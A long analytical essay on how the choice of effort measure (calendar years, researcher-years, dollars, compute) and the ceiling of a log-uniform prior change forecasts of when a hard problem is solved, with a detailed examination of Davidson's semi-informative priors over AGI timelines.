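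An error of the same proportion in every year has the same effect as a change of unit. Bonaglia and colleagues put world research spending in 2024 at $2.87 trillion in 2015 prices, while *Discovery*, a report from the US National Science Foundation's statistical agency (NCSES), puts it at $3.48 trillion. If the ratio between two such estimates is constant, a forecaster can use either, provided the ceiling is in the same dollars. Errors that affect only recent years are more serious. If half of the last decade's work was secret, the total could be far too low.

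Errors about the distant past affect a total measured in calendar time more than they affect an exponentially growing one. Moving the start of a field from fifty years ago to sixty raises its calendar-time total by 20%.

Young fields raise a different difficulty, because their totals grow faster than their yearly effort. After five years at constant size, a sixth year adds 20% to the total, even though yearly effort hasn't grown at all. More generally, if yearly effort has grown at rate r since work began n years ago, the total will grow over the coming year by

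r / [1 − (1+r)^−n].

The denominator is the share formula with T equal to the age of the field. When yearly effort grows by 10%, total effort grows by 26% in the sixth year, 16% in the eleventh and 12% in the twenty-first. After that, the total grows only slightly faster than yearly effort. A forecaster who uses the growth of a young field's staff as the growth of its total effort will therefore underestimate the chance of success. With three orders of magnitude of headroom after five years, the chance of success in the sixth year is 3.4%, but the 10% growth in staff gives 1.4%.

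When growth slows, an old field's total effort also grows faster than its yearly effort. If world research spending had always grown by 4.7% a year, the total would now equal about 22 years of present spending. If spending stopped growing today, the total would still rise by 4.5% next year. It would double in 22 years instead of 15, then take another 45 years to double again.

Price expected the growth of science to stop. In a passage that Tijssen and colleagues quote, he observed that scientists and engineers were already a couple of percent of the American workforce. Science had grown by five orders of magnitude and could not grow by another two, because there would then be more scientists than people. He expected science to reach this limit in less than a century. Yearly effort can level off long before a problem's total reaches the ceiling of a log-uniform prior, and each year after that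 covers a shorter logarithmic distance than the year before.

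## How far does the chance of success in ten years depend on the unit?

The yearly chance is the probability of success in the coming year, given no success so far. It follows from the chance for a single extra unit of effort, which Cotton-Barratt puts at 1/[x₀ × ln(b/x₀)]. If people put in R units a year, the chance for the whole year is roughly R times as large:

yearly chance ≈ (R/x₀) / ln(b/x₀).

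R/x₀ is the growth rate of the cumulative total. If a field adds 5% to its total this year, and the ceiling is a thousand times the present total, the chance of success this year is about 0.05/6.9, or 0.7%.

This approximation treats the first and last units of the year as equally likely to succeed, so it overstates the chance when the total grows quickly. For a growth rate g, the exact numerator is ln(1+g), the increase in the natural log of the total over the year. At 5% growth the correction is negligible, but at 50% it lowers the chance from 7.2% to 5.9%.

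If the total keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches the ceiling after

N = ln(b/x₀) / ln(1+g) years,

and the yearly chance is simply 1/N. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses this relation to model when a solution will arrive. Seen from today, success is equally likely in each of the next N years, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/N if the ceiling is at least ten years away.

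The yearly chance rises to 1/(N − n) after n more years without success, so compounding the first year's figure understates the ten-year chance. Ten years at a constant 5.9% would give a 45% chance of success, whereas the model gives 59%.

### Four forecasts for one field

In an invented example, researchers have worked on one problem for fifty years. The cumulative totals of researcher-years, spending and computation grow by 5%, 10% and 50% a year, respectively. A forecaster thinks the problem might need up to a thousand times the effort so far, and applies that limit to whichever measure of effort is in use.

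| | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the total | 1 year per year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| Total in ten years ÷ total now | 60/50 = 1.20 | 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 | 1.10¹⁰ = 2.59 | 1.50¹⁰ = 57.7 |
| Orders of magnitude covered | 0.079 | 0.212 | 0.414 | 1.761 |
| Headroom, in orders of magnitude | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Chance of success in ten years** | **2.6%** | **7.1%** | **13.8%** | **58.7%** |
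| Years until the total reaches the ceiling | 49,950 | 142 | 72 | 17 |
| Years until the chance of success reaches 50% | 1,531 | 71 | 36 | 8.5 |

The highest forecast is 22 times the lowest, although the field, its history and its expected future are the same in all four columns. Allowing a 20% chance that the problem has no solution would lower every forecast by a fifth and leave their ratios unchanged.

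The row for the ceiling explains most of the disagreement. Combined with a growth rate, a ceiling of "at most three more orders of magnitude" sets a date by which the problem is certain to be solved. That date is 17 years away if effort is measured in compute, 72 years away in dollars, and 142 years away in researcher-years. In calendar years, the ceiling rules out almost nothing, because the problem could remain open until the field is 50,000 years old.

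The four versions are different beliefs. Under the compute version, a solution 30 years from now is impossible. Under the researcher version, it is about as likely as a solution next year. Under the calendar version, a solution within 30 years would be surprisingly early.

Exponential growth that multiplies total effort by a thousand also multiplies yearly effort by a thousand. A field that now spends $1 billion a year would therefore be spending $1 trillion a year as it approached the dollar ceiling. A forecaster who doubts that anyone would pay that much has reason to doubt the growth rate and the date calculated from it.

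### Giving every measure the same deadline

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the ceilings, keep the researcher-year ceiling and convert it into the other measures. The researcher total reaches it in 142 years. Over that time, growth of 10% a year multiplies total spending by 5.9 orders of magnitude, and growth of 50% multiplies total compute by 24.9. With those converted ceilings, the ten-year forecasts are:

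- researcher-years: 0.212/3 = 7.1%
- dollars: 0.414/5.9 = 7.1%
- compute: 1.761/24.9 = 7.1%

The differences between 7.1%, 13.8% and 58.7% came entirely from the ceilings. This was inevitable because totals that grow exponentially are powers of one another, and a log-uniform variable is still log-uniform when raised to a power.

The agreement doesn't make 7.1% correct, because the forecaster could equally well have kept the dollar or compute ceiling and converted the others to match. The next table shows the forecasts from keeping each measure's ceiling in turn. Its last column gives the forecast from a log-uniform prior over calendar years with the same deadline.

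| Ceiling kept at three orders of magnitude | Deadline | Headroom in researcher-years | Headroom in dollars | Headroom in compute | Ten-year chance in all three | Ten-year chance in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 142 years | 3 | 5.9 | 24.9 | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| Dollars | 72 years | 1.5 | 3 | 12.8 | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Compute | 17 years | 0.36 | 0.71 | 3 | 58.7% | 62.2% |

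Each row is coherent, but a forecaster can keep at most one of the three thousandfold ceilings, and coherence doesn't determine which. A forecaster who learns that a thousandfold ceiling in researcher-years implies 24.9 orders of magnitude in compute may decide that the compute figure is absurd and bring the deadline forward. But keeping the thousandfold ceiling in compute has an odd implication too, that the problem can't need more than 2.3 times the researcher-years already spent.

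### What remains is the shape

Calendar years don't fall into line. With the researcher-year deadline, the field will be 192 years old when the total reaches the ceiling, so the headroom is ln(192/50) and the ten-year chance is

ln(60/50) / ln(192/50) = 13.6%.

The researcher-year prior gives 7.1% with the same deadline. The ceilings now match, so this difference comes from the shape of the prior alone.

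The log-uniform prior over researcher-years spreads its probability evenly over the next 142 years. The log-uniform prior over calendar years gives equal probability to equal percentage increases in the field's age, so the next 48 years, in which the age rises from 50 to 98, get as much probability as the 94 years that follow. The chance of success therefore reaches 50% after 48 years under the calendar prior, compared with 71 under the researcher-year prior. Any given year has a higher probability under the calendar prior until about 55 years from now, and a lower one after that.

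The two effects move the calendar-year forecast in opposite directions. In the first table, calendar years gave the lowest chance of the four, entirely because a thousandfold ceiling in calendar years is so remote. Replacing that ceiling with the researcher-year deadline raises the forecast from 2.6% to 13.6%. With a common deadline, calendar years give the highest chance in every row of the second table. Counting calendar years is therefore the cautious choice only when the ceiling is remote enough.

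The shape matters most when the deadline is far away compared with the field's age. In the coming year, the ratio of the calendar chance to the chance from exponentially growing effort is approximately

(N/A) / ln(1 + N/A),

where A is the age of the field and N is the number of years to the deadline. If N is small compared with A, the ratio is close to 1, because a short stretch of a logarithmic scale is almost straight. This is why the two forecasts nearly agree in the compute row, where the deadline is only 17 years away. With the 142-year deadline, a field that was 500 years old would have a ten-year chance of 7.9% under the calendar prior, barely more than the 7.1% from researcher-years. A field that was ten years old would have 25.5%.

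If the ceiling is remote, the calendar prior also implies that a problem becomes less likely to be solved in any given year as it ages. Mathematical conjectures offer a rough comparison. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that the share of notable conjectures still unresolved falls by half about every 117 years, which corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 0.6%. This constant rate is only weak evidence against the calendar prior, because the sample consists of conjectures listed on Wikipedia, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually settled it.

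### If effort stops growing

All of these deadlines assume that yearly effort keeps growing. If it instead stays at today's pace, the total still rises, but by the same amount each year.

The forecast then depends on how large the total is compared with the current pace. A total that has grown steadily at rate g equals 1/ln(1+g) years of work at today's pace. For researcher-years this is 20.5 years. (The earlier table of growth rates gives 21 because it divides the total by the latest full year's effort, which is slightly below the pace at the end of that year.) Ten more years at the same pace multiply the total by 30.5/20.5, or 1.49, so the chance of success is ln 1.49 / ln 1,000, or 5.8%.

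| Ceiling three orders of magnitude away in each measure | Researcher-years | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far, in years of work at today's pace | 20.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Total in ten years ÷ total now | 1.49 | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| Ten-year chance if growth continues | 7.1% | 13.8% | 58.7% |
| **Ten-year chance if growth stops** | **5.8%** | **9.7%** | **23.5%** |
| Yearly chance in the first year after growth stops | 0.69% | 1.32% | 4.9% |
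| Yearly chance in the eleventh year | 0.50% | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Yearly chance in the eleventh year if growth had continued | 0.76% | 1.60% | 14.2% |

The faster a measure was growing, the more its forecast falls. The ten-year chance falls by less than a fifth when effort is measured in researcher-years, and by three-fifths when it is measured in compute. The compute forecast is also the most sensitive to how "today's pace" is defined. It drops to 21% if effort is held at the past year's average instead.

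After growth stops, the yearly chance of success declines. R is constant while x₀ keeps rising, so R/x₀ shrinks. The headroom in the denominator also shrinks, because each failure confines the remaining probability to a smaller range. This raises the chance, but the headroom shrinks much more slowly than R/x₀. Over ten years, the compute total grows fivefold, so the percentage that each further year adds to it falls by four-fifths, while the headroom falls only from 3 orders of magnitude to 2.3.

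At today's pace, total compute would take another 900 years to reach 37% of the ceiling, when the yearly chance of success would begin to rise again. It would take about 2,500 years to reach the ceiling, compared with 17 if growth had continued.

This also explains why the measures still give different forecasts if the pace stays constant from now on. Each total then grows linearly, as calendar time does, but from a different starting amount. The compute total equals only 2.5 years of work at today's pace, the researcher total equals 20.5 years, and the calendar total is the field's full 50 years. Ten more years therefore increase the compute total by the largest proportion and the calendar total by the smallest.

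Forecasts with converted ceilings also diverge if growth stops. The forecaster who kept the researcher-year ceiling and set the others at 5.9 orders of magnitude in dollars and 24.9 in compute got 7.1% in all three units. If growth stops and the ceilings stay the same, the forecasts become 5.8% in researcher-years, 5.0% in dollars and 2.8% in compute. Compute, which gave by far the highest chance in the first table, now gives the lowest. The 24.9 figure came from extending a growth rate over 142 years, so it is only as reliable as that extrapolation.

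The forecaster can convert the ceiling again, using the new growth path. At today's pace, the field needs about 20,000 years to reach the researcher-year ceiling, and by then compute will have risen by only 3.9 orders of magnitude. The forecasts are then 5.8% for researcher-years, 8.8% for dollars and 18.0% for compute. The field now reaches all three ceilings at the same time, so the forecasts differ because the priors have different shapes. The totals are no longer powers of one another, so no choice of ceiling can make a prior log-uniform in all three units.

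If the total keeps growing exponentially but takes twice as long to double, the deadline is twice as far away and the ten-year chance halves. For compute, it would fall from 58.7% to 29.3%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a similar proportionality in a different model, where halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In practice, the total takes some time to settle at the slower rate.

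### Would anyone really reuse the same headroom?

A coherent forecaster would not believe both that the problem will certainly be solved within 17 years and that it has an even chance of remaining open for 71. Anyone who worked out the dates would notice the conflict. On this view, the first table shows the forecasts of a careless person, and choosing between researcher-years, dollars and compute would not change a careful forecaster's estimate.

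The mathematics supports this as long as the growth rates hold. But the careful person needs a ceiling to convert, and people usually set a ceiling by guessing a multiple of past effort in whatever unit they have at hand. Cotton-Barratt's examples work this way. In one, a problem has at least a 50% chance of being solved before people have done a thousand times as much research as they have so far. In another, the chance is two-thirds by a hundred times. For nuclear fusion, he supposes a 50% chance by the time people have spent a hundred times the resources to date, with yearly spending of $5 billion. He offers these as rough illustrations and puts no date on any of them. If total spending on fusion grew by 5% a year, it would reach the hundredfold mark in 94 years, and at 10% it would take 48.

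People seem to think in larger multiples when the measure is compute. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks what someone could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much compute, a multiple that few people would propose for researchers. So people may make some allowance for growth without calculating it. In the invented field, though, only an exact allowance would remove the disagreement. Twelve orders of magnitude in compute correspond to 68 years of growth, which is close to the dollar deadline but less than half the researcher deadline.

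*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports experimental evidence that people's estimates are biased towards giving equal probability to each of the events they are shown, so their answers depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. An interviewer who asks about the next three factors of ten in compute may get roughly a third for each, and one who asks about the next three half-centuries may get roughly a third for each of those. In the invented field, the first set of answers puts all the probability within 17 years, and the second spreads it over 150. The study concerns lists of events, not ceilings, but anyone who lists events for a difficulty forecast also has to decide where the list ends.

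Cotton-Barratt thinks the ceiling can hardly change the final answer by more than about an order of magnitude, because it enters the formula through a logarithm. The example stays within that limit, with the reused ceilings making the compute forecast a little over eight times the researcher forecast. An eightfold error may not change which of two very different causes a funder prefers, but it is the difference between expecting a solution this decade and thinking one unlikely.

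His model was also built for a question on which growth rates have much less influence. He wanted to know the value of adding one more unit of effort today. Suppose that a solution is worth B for every year sooner it arrives, that other funders don't react, and that yearly effort grows at rate g from its present level R. If the solution would otherwise come in year n, an extra unit today brings it forward by one unit's share of that year's effort, which is 1/[R(1+g)ⁿ] of a year. For small g and a distant ceiling, adding up over all the years gives

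value ≈ [p × g / ln(b/x₀)] × (B/R) × (1/g) = pB / [R × ln(b/x₀)],

where p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches b. The first bracket is the yearly chance, and 1/g comes from summing the shrinking contributions of later years. The growth rate cancels. Faster growth makes success in any given year more likely, but it also makes the extra unit a smaller part of the effort in that year.

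Assuming fusion would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, Cotton-Barratt estimates that each extra dollar of spending yields about $22 of benefit. That estimate is nearly the same whether spending grows by 5% or 10% a year, but the faster growth raises the chance of success within ten years from 5.3% to 10.3%. A rough guess at the headroom may therefore be good enough for deciding whether fusion deserves more money but a poor basis for predicting when it will work.

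A forecaster who wants a date has to check each ceiling against a growth path. Davidson did something similar in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. His framework has no ceiling, but it needs a chance of success for the first trial, which has a similar influence on the forecast. When he switched from calendar years to researcher-years, he chose that chance so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast in either unit.

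## What happened when a forecast of artificial general intelligence counted years, researchers and compute?

Davidson's report is the fullest published test of how the choice of effort measure changes a forecast. He estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as programs that match people at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost. His central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted compute.

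His main prior is not log-uniform. It has no ceiling, and each failure makes him less confident about the next attempt, whereas a log-uniform forecaster becomes more confident about the next doubling. The forecast uses data only up to 2020 and deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work people put into AI each year, and that AGI hasn't arrived. The percentages are what such a person might have believed in 2021, so they are no guide to the chances today. Within his framework, another five years without AGI would have cut his overall estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

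| Measure of effort | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low estimates combine a pessimistic view of the problem with slow growth in effort, and the high ones an optimistic view with fast growth. Within one measure, the high estimate is six to eleven times the low one, but changing the measure changes the central estimate by less than a factor of four.

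### The four inputs

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The trial definition is the amount of extra effort that counts as one trial, such as a calendar year. Only failures after the start date count, and he usually sets that date at 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The first-trial probability is the chance of success he would have given the first trial before anyone had tried. The number of virtual successes, usually 1, controls how quickly his estimate of the chance of success falls as failures accumulate.

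If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of

1 / (N + n/v).

With one virtual success, multiplying out the chances of failure gives a simple formula for the chance of success within the next m trials:

m / (N − 1 + n + m).

When each trial is a calendar year, his central first-trial probability is 1/300. By 2020, 64 years had failed and 16 remained until 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule of succession is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2, which he rejects because it gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research.

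The 1/300 comes from comparisons with other projects. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and then allows for the failures this list leaves out. He settles on a 25% chance of success within a century of work, which corresponds to 1/300. Mathematical conjectures would suggest about 1/170, but he considers them the least informative comparison. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Using 1/100 instead gives a calendar forecast of 8.9%, and using 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, treats these comparisons and the upward adjustments for the other measures as the most important part of the framework.

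The framework works badly for someone who is fairly confident of an upper limit on the compute AGI needs. The Open Philanthropy report gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computing operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each factor of ten is a trial, the framework gives AGI a better than even chance by 10²³ operations, while a prior that spread the 90% log-uniformly over the range would not reach an even chance until about 10³¹. Because the framework has a long tail, it has to concentrate probability near the bottom of the range to leave only 10% above 10⁴⁰.

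### Three ways to count researchers

A forecaster who counts researchers still has to define one trial. Davidson considered defining it as a researcher-year, a 1% rise in the number of researchers within a given calendar year, or a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years.

Suppose that a field starts with 10 researchers and grows by 11% a year. The numbers of trials are then roughly as follows.

| One trial is | Trials in the starting year | Trials 32 years later | Trials 64 years later | Pattern |
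|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 10 | 280 | 8,000 | Exponential growth |
| A 1% rise in that year's researchers | 230 | 570 | 900 | Linear growth |
| A 1% rise in the cumulative total | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Constant |

The headcount definition starts from a single researcher each year and counts the 1% increases needed to reach that year's number of researchers. This allows for diminishing returns to adding people within a year, but not across years. The cumulative definition allows for both. Its figure of 10.5 assumes that the total was already growing by 11% at the start. Only the change in the numbers over time matters, because he chooses the first-trial probability to suit the definition.

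He rejects the single researcher-year because it concentrates the probability in a narrow span of years. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI is still undeveloped after R researcher-years is

M / (M + R),

where M is the median number of researcher-years the forecaster expected it to take. This chance falls from 75% to 25% as R rises from a third of M to three times M, which is a ninefold increase. At 11% growth, a ninefold increase takes 21 years. Half of the probability therefore falls within a span of 21 years, and 80% falls within 42 years, no matter how hard the forecaster thinks the problem is. A larger M only moves the span to a later date.

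Someone deeply uncertain about AGI should not have been so sure of its date. This prior also exceeds Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit, since it assigns 52% of the probability to the tenfold range centred on M.

If the work keeps failing, the yearly chance of success levels off at about 10%, because each year adds 11% to the total number of trials. Davidson objects that someone who counted this way would be as optimistic about the next year after a thousand years of failure as they were at the start.

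The cumulative definition avoids both problems. With the first-trial probability he chose, half of the probability falls between 40 and 362 years after 1956, even if 11% growth could continue that long. No tenfold increase in cumulative effort holds more than about 15% of the probability. He thinks the headcount definition also gives plausible results, but he prefers the cumulative one, partly because it fits a standard economic model of research.

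On a log scale of total researcher-years, the prior he chose starts nearly flat and slopes gently downwards. At the amount of research he expected in 2036, its height is about 36% of its starting value. It is therefore closer to log-uniform than the word "trial" suggests, though it has no sharp cutoff at its upper end.

### Matching researchers to calendar years

After Davidson changed the definition of a trial, he needed a new first-trial probability. He converted the calendar figure so that the two measures would agree for an ordinary research field, rather than looking up how many researcher-years earlier breakthroughs took.

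He sets ordinary growth at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. A 4.3% increase in total researcher-years therefore counts as one ordinary year of progress.

He estimated that AI research was actually growing by about 11% a year. Each calendar year then contains ln 1.11 / ln 1.043, or 2.5, ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159, the 16 years ahead become 40, and the formula gives

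40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

The number of trials ahead rises by a factor of 2.5, but the forecast only doubles, because faster growth also means more failures in the past. For the same reason, the chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast research grows, provided it has always grown at that rate and continues to.

This calibration resembles converting a ceiling from one measure to another, except that he converted at the growth rate of a typical field because he wanted AI's unusual growth to count. Converting at AI's actual growth rate would have made the two forecasts identical. The rise from 4% to 8% therefore comes entirely from the gap between the two growth rates, 4.3% and 11%, both of which are uncertain.

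The 4.3% is the growth rate for American research as a whole, in which large fields count for more. Davidson notes that a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could produce the same overall rate. A typical field might then grow faster than 4.3%, and AI's growth would look less exceptional. If a typical field grows at 8.6%, the researcher-year forecast drops to 5.1%.

The 11% is mainly a count of peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades, since he found no direct record of how the number of researchers had grown. Other indicators give quite different rates:

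| Indicator | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| AI publications in OECD data, ten years to 2019 | 3% |
| AI publications in OECD data, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers, about 20 years to 2019 | 11% |
| Published researchers in 2019, assuming 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| Technology researchers worldwide in 2017, assuming 10 in 1956 | 17% |
| Attendance at the largest conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |

At 3% growth the forecast would be 3.2%, lower than the calendar forecast, and at 21% growth it would be 11%. Researcher-years give a higher forecast than calendar years only if AI research has grown unusually fast. For a problem that people have largely abandoned, such as turning lead into gold by alchemy, researcher-years would give a lower forecast.

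### Five doublings of compute for one of research

For compute, one trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred the total compute used in AI research so far, but that is harder to measure and forecast. The two grow at the same rate if the largest system uses a constant share of the total.

To get a first-trial probability for compute, he needed an exchange rate, the number of doublings of compute that are worth one doubling of total researcher-years. He based it on ImageNet, a popular test of image recognition. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, in seven years. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time. One doubling of researcher-years was therefore worth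 about 5.5 doublings of compute, and he used 5 as his central estimate.

With 4.3% annual growth, research takes 16.5 ordinary years to double, so at this exchange rate one doubling of compute is worth 3.3 ordinary years. The Open Philanthropy report starts the count with the compute that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending increased compute by 17.7 orders of magnitude, or 59 doublings.

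For the years to 2036, the report assumes that the price falls by another two orders of magnitude. It then considers two levels of spending on the largest system: a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. All the measures can be put into ordinary years and entered in the same formula:

| Measure | Failed so far, in ordinary years | Ahead by 2036, in ordinary years | Chance from the formula | Published chance |
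|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 159 | 40 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Compute, $100 million | 193 | 37 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Compute, $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12.3% | 13% |

At the lower level of spending, measuring effort in compute gives a slightly lower forecast than measuring it in researcher-years, although compute had grown far faster. Converting compute into its research equivalent removes most of that growth, because each doubling of compute counts for only a fifth as much as a doubling of research.

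The arbitrary starting point of $1 has little effect. Starting with $1,000 of compute in 1956 instead of $1 removes three orders of magnitude of failure but raises the forecast with $100 million of spending only from 6.9% to 7.4%. Under a log-uniform prior, the starting point would have no effect.

### How firm is the exchange rate?

The estimate of 5.5 rests on only seven years of progress on one image test. As Davidson points out, researchers also contribute in ways that this test doesn't measure, such as inventing new kinds of system, so the true rate may be higher. It may also be lower, because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. If growing compute was partly responsible for the 44-fold gain, the calculation gives the researchers too much credit.

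The rate also depends on the same uncertain growth figure as before. If research grew by 21% a year, as conference attendance did, total researcher-years nearly quadrupled over the seven years, and the rate is 2.8. If research grew by only 3% a year, the rate is 18.

To recalculate the exchange rate for another period or another kind of AI system, a forecaster needs two growth rates:

exchange rate = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of total research).

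The ImageNet gain was 1.72-fold a year. The table shows how faster algorithmic progress would change the exchange rate and the compute forecast for 2036, assuming spending of $1 billion, the middle figure in his final calculation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Exchange rate, research growing 11% | Chance by 2036 | Exchange rate, research growing 21% | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72-fold (ImageNet) | 5.2 | 8.6% | 2.8 | 11.6% |
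| 2-fold | 6.6 | 7.4% | 3.6 | 10.4% |
| 3-fold | 10.5 | 5.5% | 5.8 | 8.1% |
| 10-fold | 22 | 3.0% | 12 | 4.9% |

If algorithms improved threefold a year while research grew by 11%, the exchange rate would double. If research growth had also risen to 21%, the rate would be 5.8, close to the original. To update the rate, a forecaster therefore needs to know both how much algorithms improved and how much research produced that improvement.

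Faster algorithmic progress lowers the forecast, although one might expect AGI to arrive sooner if researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. This happens because the exchange rate sets only the value of compute relative to research. Davidson had already set the value of research by comparison with calendar years, so evidence that research achieves more can only reduce the value of compute. Someone who set the value of compute first would instead use the same evidence to increase the value of research, which would raise the researcher-year forecast. The ImageNet data don't show which approach is right.

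### Why the compute forecast was 15%

The exchange rate alone took the compute forecast to only about 10%, averaging over the two levels of spending. The other five percentage points came from biology-based models, which the Open Philanthropy report describes as highly speculative.

One of these models gives AGI a 50% chance by the time the largest system uses 10²⁴ operations, an estimate of the computation in a human brain from birth to age 30. Another gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of the computation in all animal nervous systems over evolution, and counts failures only after 10²¹ operations. The remaining model in the average is a log-uniform prior over compute.

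| Model | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7% | 13% |
| Human lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| **Average** | **11%** | **20%** |

The evolution model's halfway point is 17 orders of magnitude further away than the lifetime model's, but it gives a higher chance because it starts counting failures later. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the evolution model includes only 2.5 orders of magnitude of failure. The lifetime model counts failures from 1956, so it includes nearly 18.

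The evolution and log-uniform models both start late and make up half of the average, so the central compute estimate of 15% reflects a later start date as well as a different measure. When the report gives no weight to late starts, the estimate is 12%. This is the fairer comparison with the calendar and researcher-year estimates of 4% and 8%, which both count from 1956, though it still includes the lifetime model. Starting the researcher-year count in 2000 would have raised its central estimate from 8% to 10%.

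### When the measure matters more

The choice of measure affects the forecast more when the history is longer. Someone might argue that the count should begin in 5000 BC because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and every calendar year counted equally, that start date lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%.

But technological progress was far slower in ancient times than in recent ones. Davidson therefore reweighted the years in three ways: by world population, by economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, which he used as a proxy for technological progress. He scaled the weights so that a year since 1956 still counted as one on average. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 years, and the forecast was between 2.7% and 3.1%. Reweighting the years raised the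 forecast more than twelvefold, a larger effect than switching from calendar years to compute had in his main results.

For dates far in the future, counting researchers can give a lower chance of success than counting years, because the number of researchers must eventually level off. The Open Philanthropy report works through a case in which research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and the number of researchers then stays constant. The table shows the chance that AGI would still not exist.

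| Years since research began | Counting calendar years | Counting researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% |
| 300 | 50% | 60% |
| 600 | 33% | 58% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% |

The two measures agree until growth stops because he calibrated them to agree at 4.3%. After that, the forecasts differ greatly. In the researcher-year version, more than a thousand further years of work at a constant pace achieve less than the first 150 years of growth.

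The choice of measure also affects how much past failure raises the probability that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, the failures up to 2020 raise it to 23% when trials are calendar years and to 28% when they are 1% increases in researcher-years. When the measure grows faster, the same 64 years contain more failed trials, so the lack of success is more surprising.

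### Is AI research really a series of trials?

Davidson admits that the assumption is unrealistic. AGI depends on many earlier advances, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957, yet the calendar version makes 1957 the most likely year. He discusses this objection in more detail in his reply to Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

When trials are percentage increases, it isn't obvious what the first trial would be. Going from no research to one researcher-year is an infinite percentage increase, which seems to imply infinitely many trials. He answers that some relevant research had taken place before 1956, so the count starts above zero. For compute, he assumes that the first dollar's worth could not have produced AGI.

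His simplest reply to the objection about early years is to start the count later, when success became possible. For example, if AI researchers had no hope of success in their first decade, the count could begin in 1966. He concedes that the chance would still jump from zero in that year, whereas a realistic chance would rise gradually.

He also tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so this change shifted probability from the early decades to later ones. The calendar forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. In another version, the steps had to happen in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the original model's.

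These results depend on excluding evidence about how many achievements remain. The model assumes only that at least one is missing, and after 64 years it assigns substantial probability to there being just one left. Someone who knew that three independent achievements were still missing would give AGI a much lower probability. In the Open Philanthropy report, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing and 0.8% if three are.

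Davidson's broadest defence is that the trials are only a way to generate a probability distribution over total effort. He argues that any other reasonable distribution would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, provided it was based on the same assumptions about the problem's initial difficulty, the implications of past failure and the growth of effort. He acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive.

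Even if he is right, a factor of two is the entire gap between his calendar and researcher-year forecasts. Moving probability away from the early trials would leave that gap intact only if it affected both forecasts equally, and it might not, because by 2020 the researcher-year version had gone through two and a half times as many ordinary years as the calendar version.

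## What does a log-uniform prior over training compute imply, in 2020 and now?

Davidson's compute forecast averages four models, one of which is log-uniform. That model measures effort by the compute used in the largest training run. Davidson assumed that AGI was unlikely to arrive with less than 10²¹ operations and very likely to have arrived by 10⁴¹. The model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between these limits, so each gets 4%, and puts the other 20% above 10⁴¹.

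The Open Philanthropy report notes that if the ceiling of such a prior is arbitrary, the chance of success at each step is arbitrary too. Only for training compute does the report give a ceiling that might be suitable, 10⁴¹, so the model is only as good as the argument for that figure.

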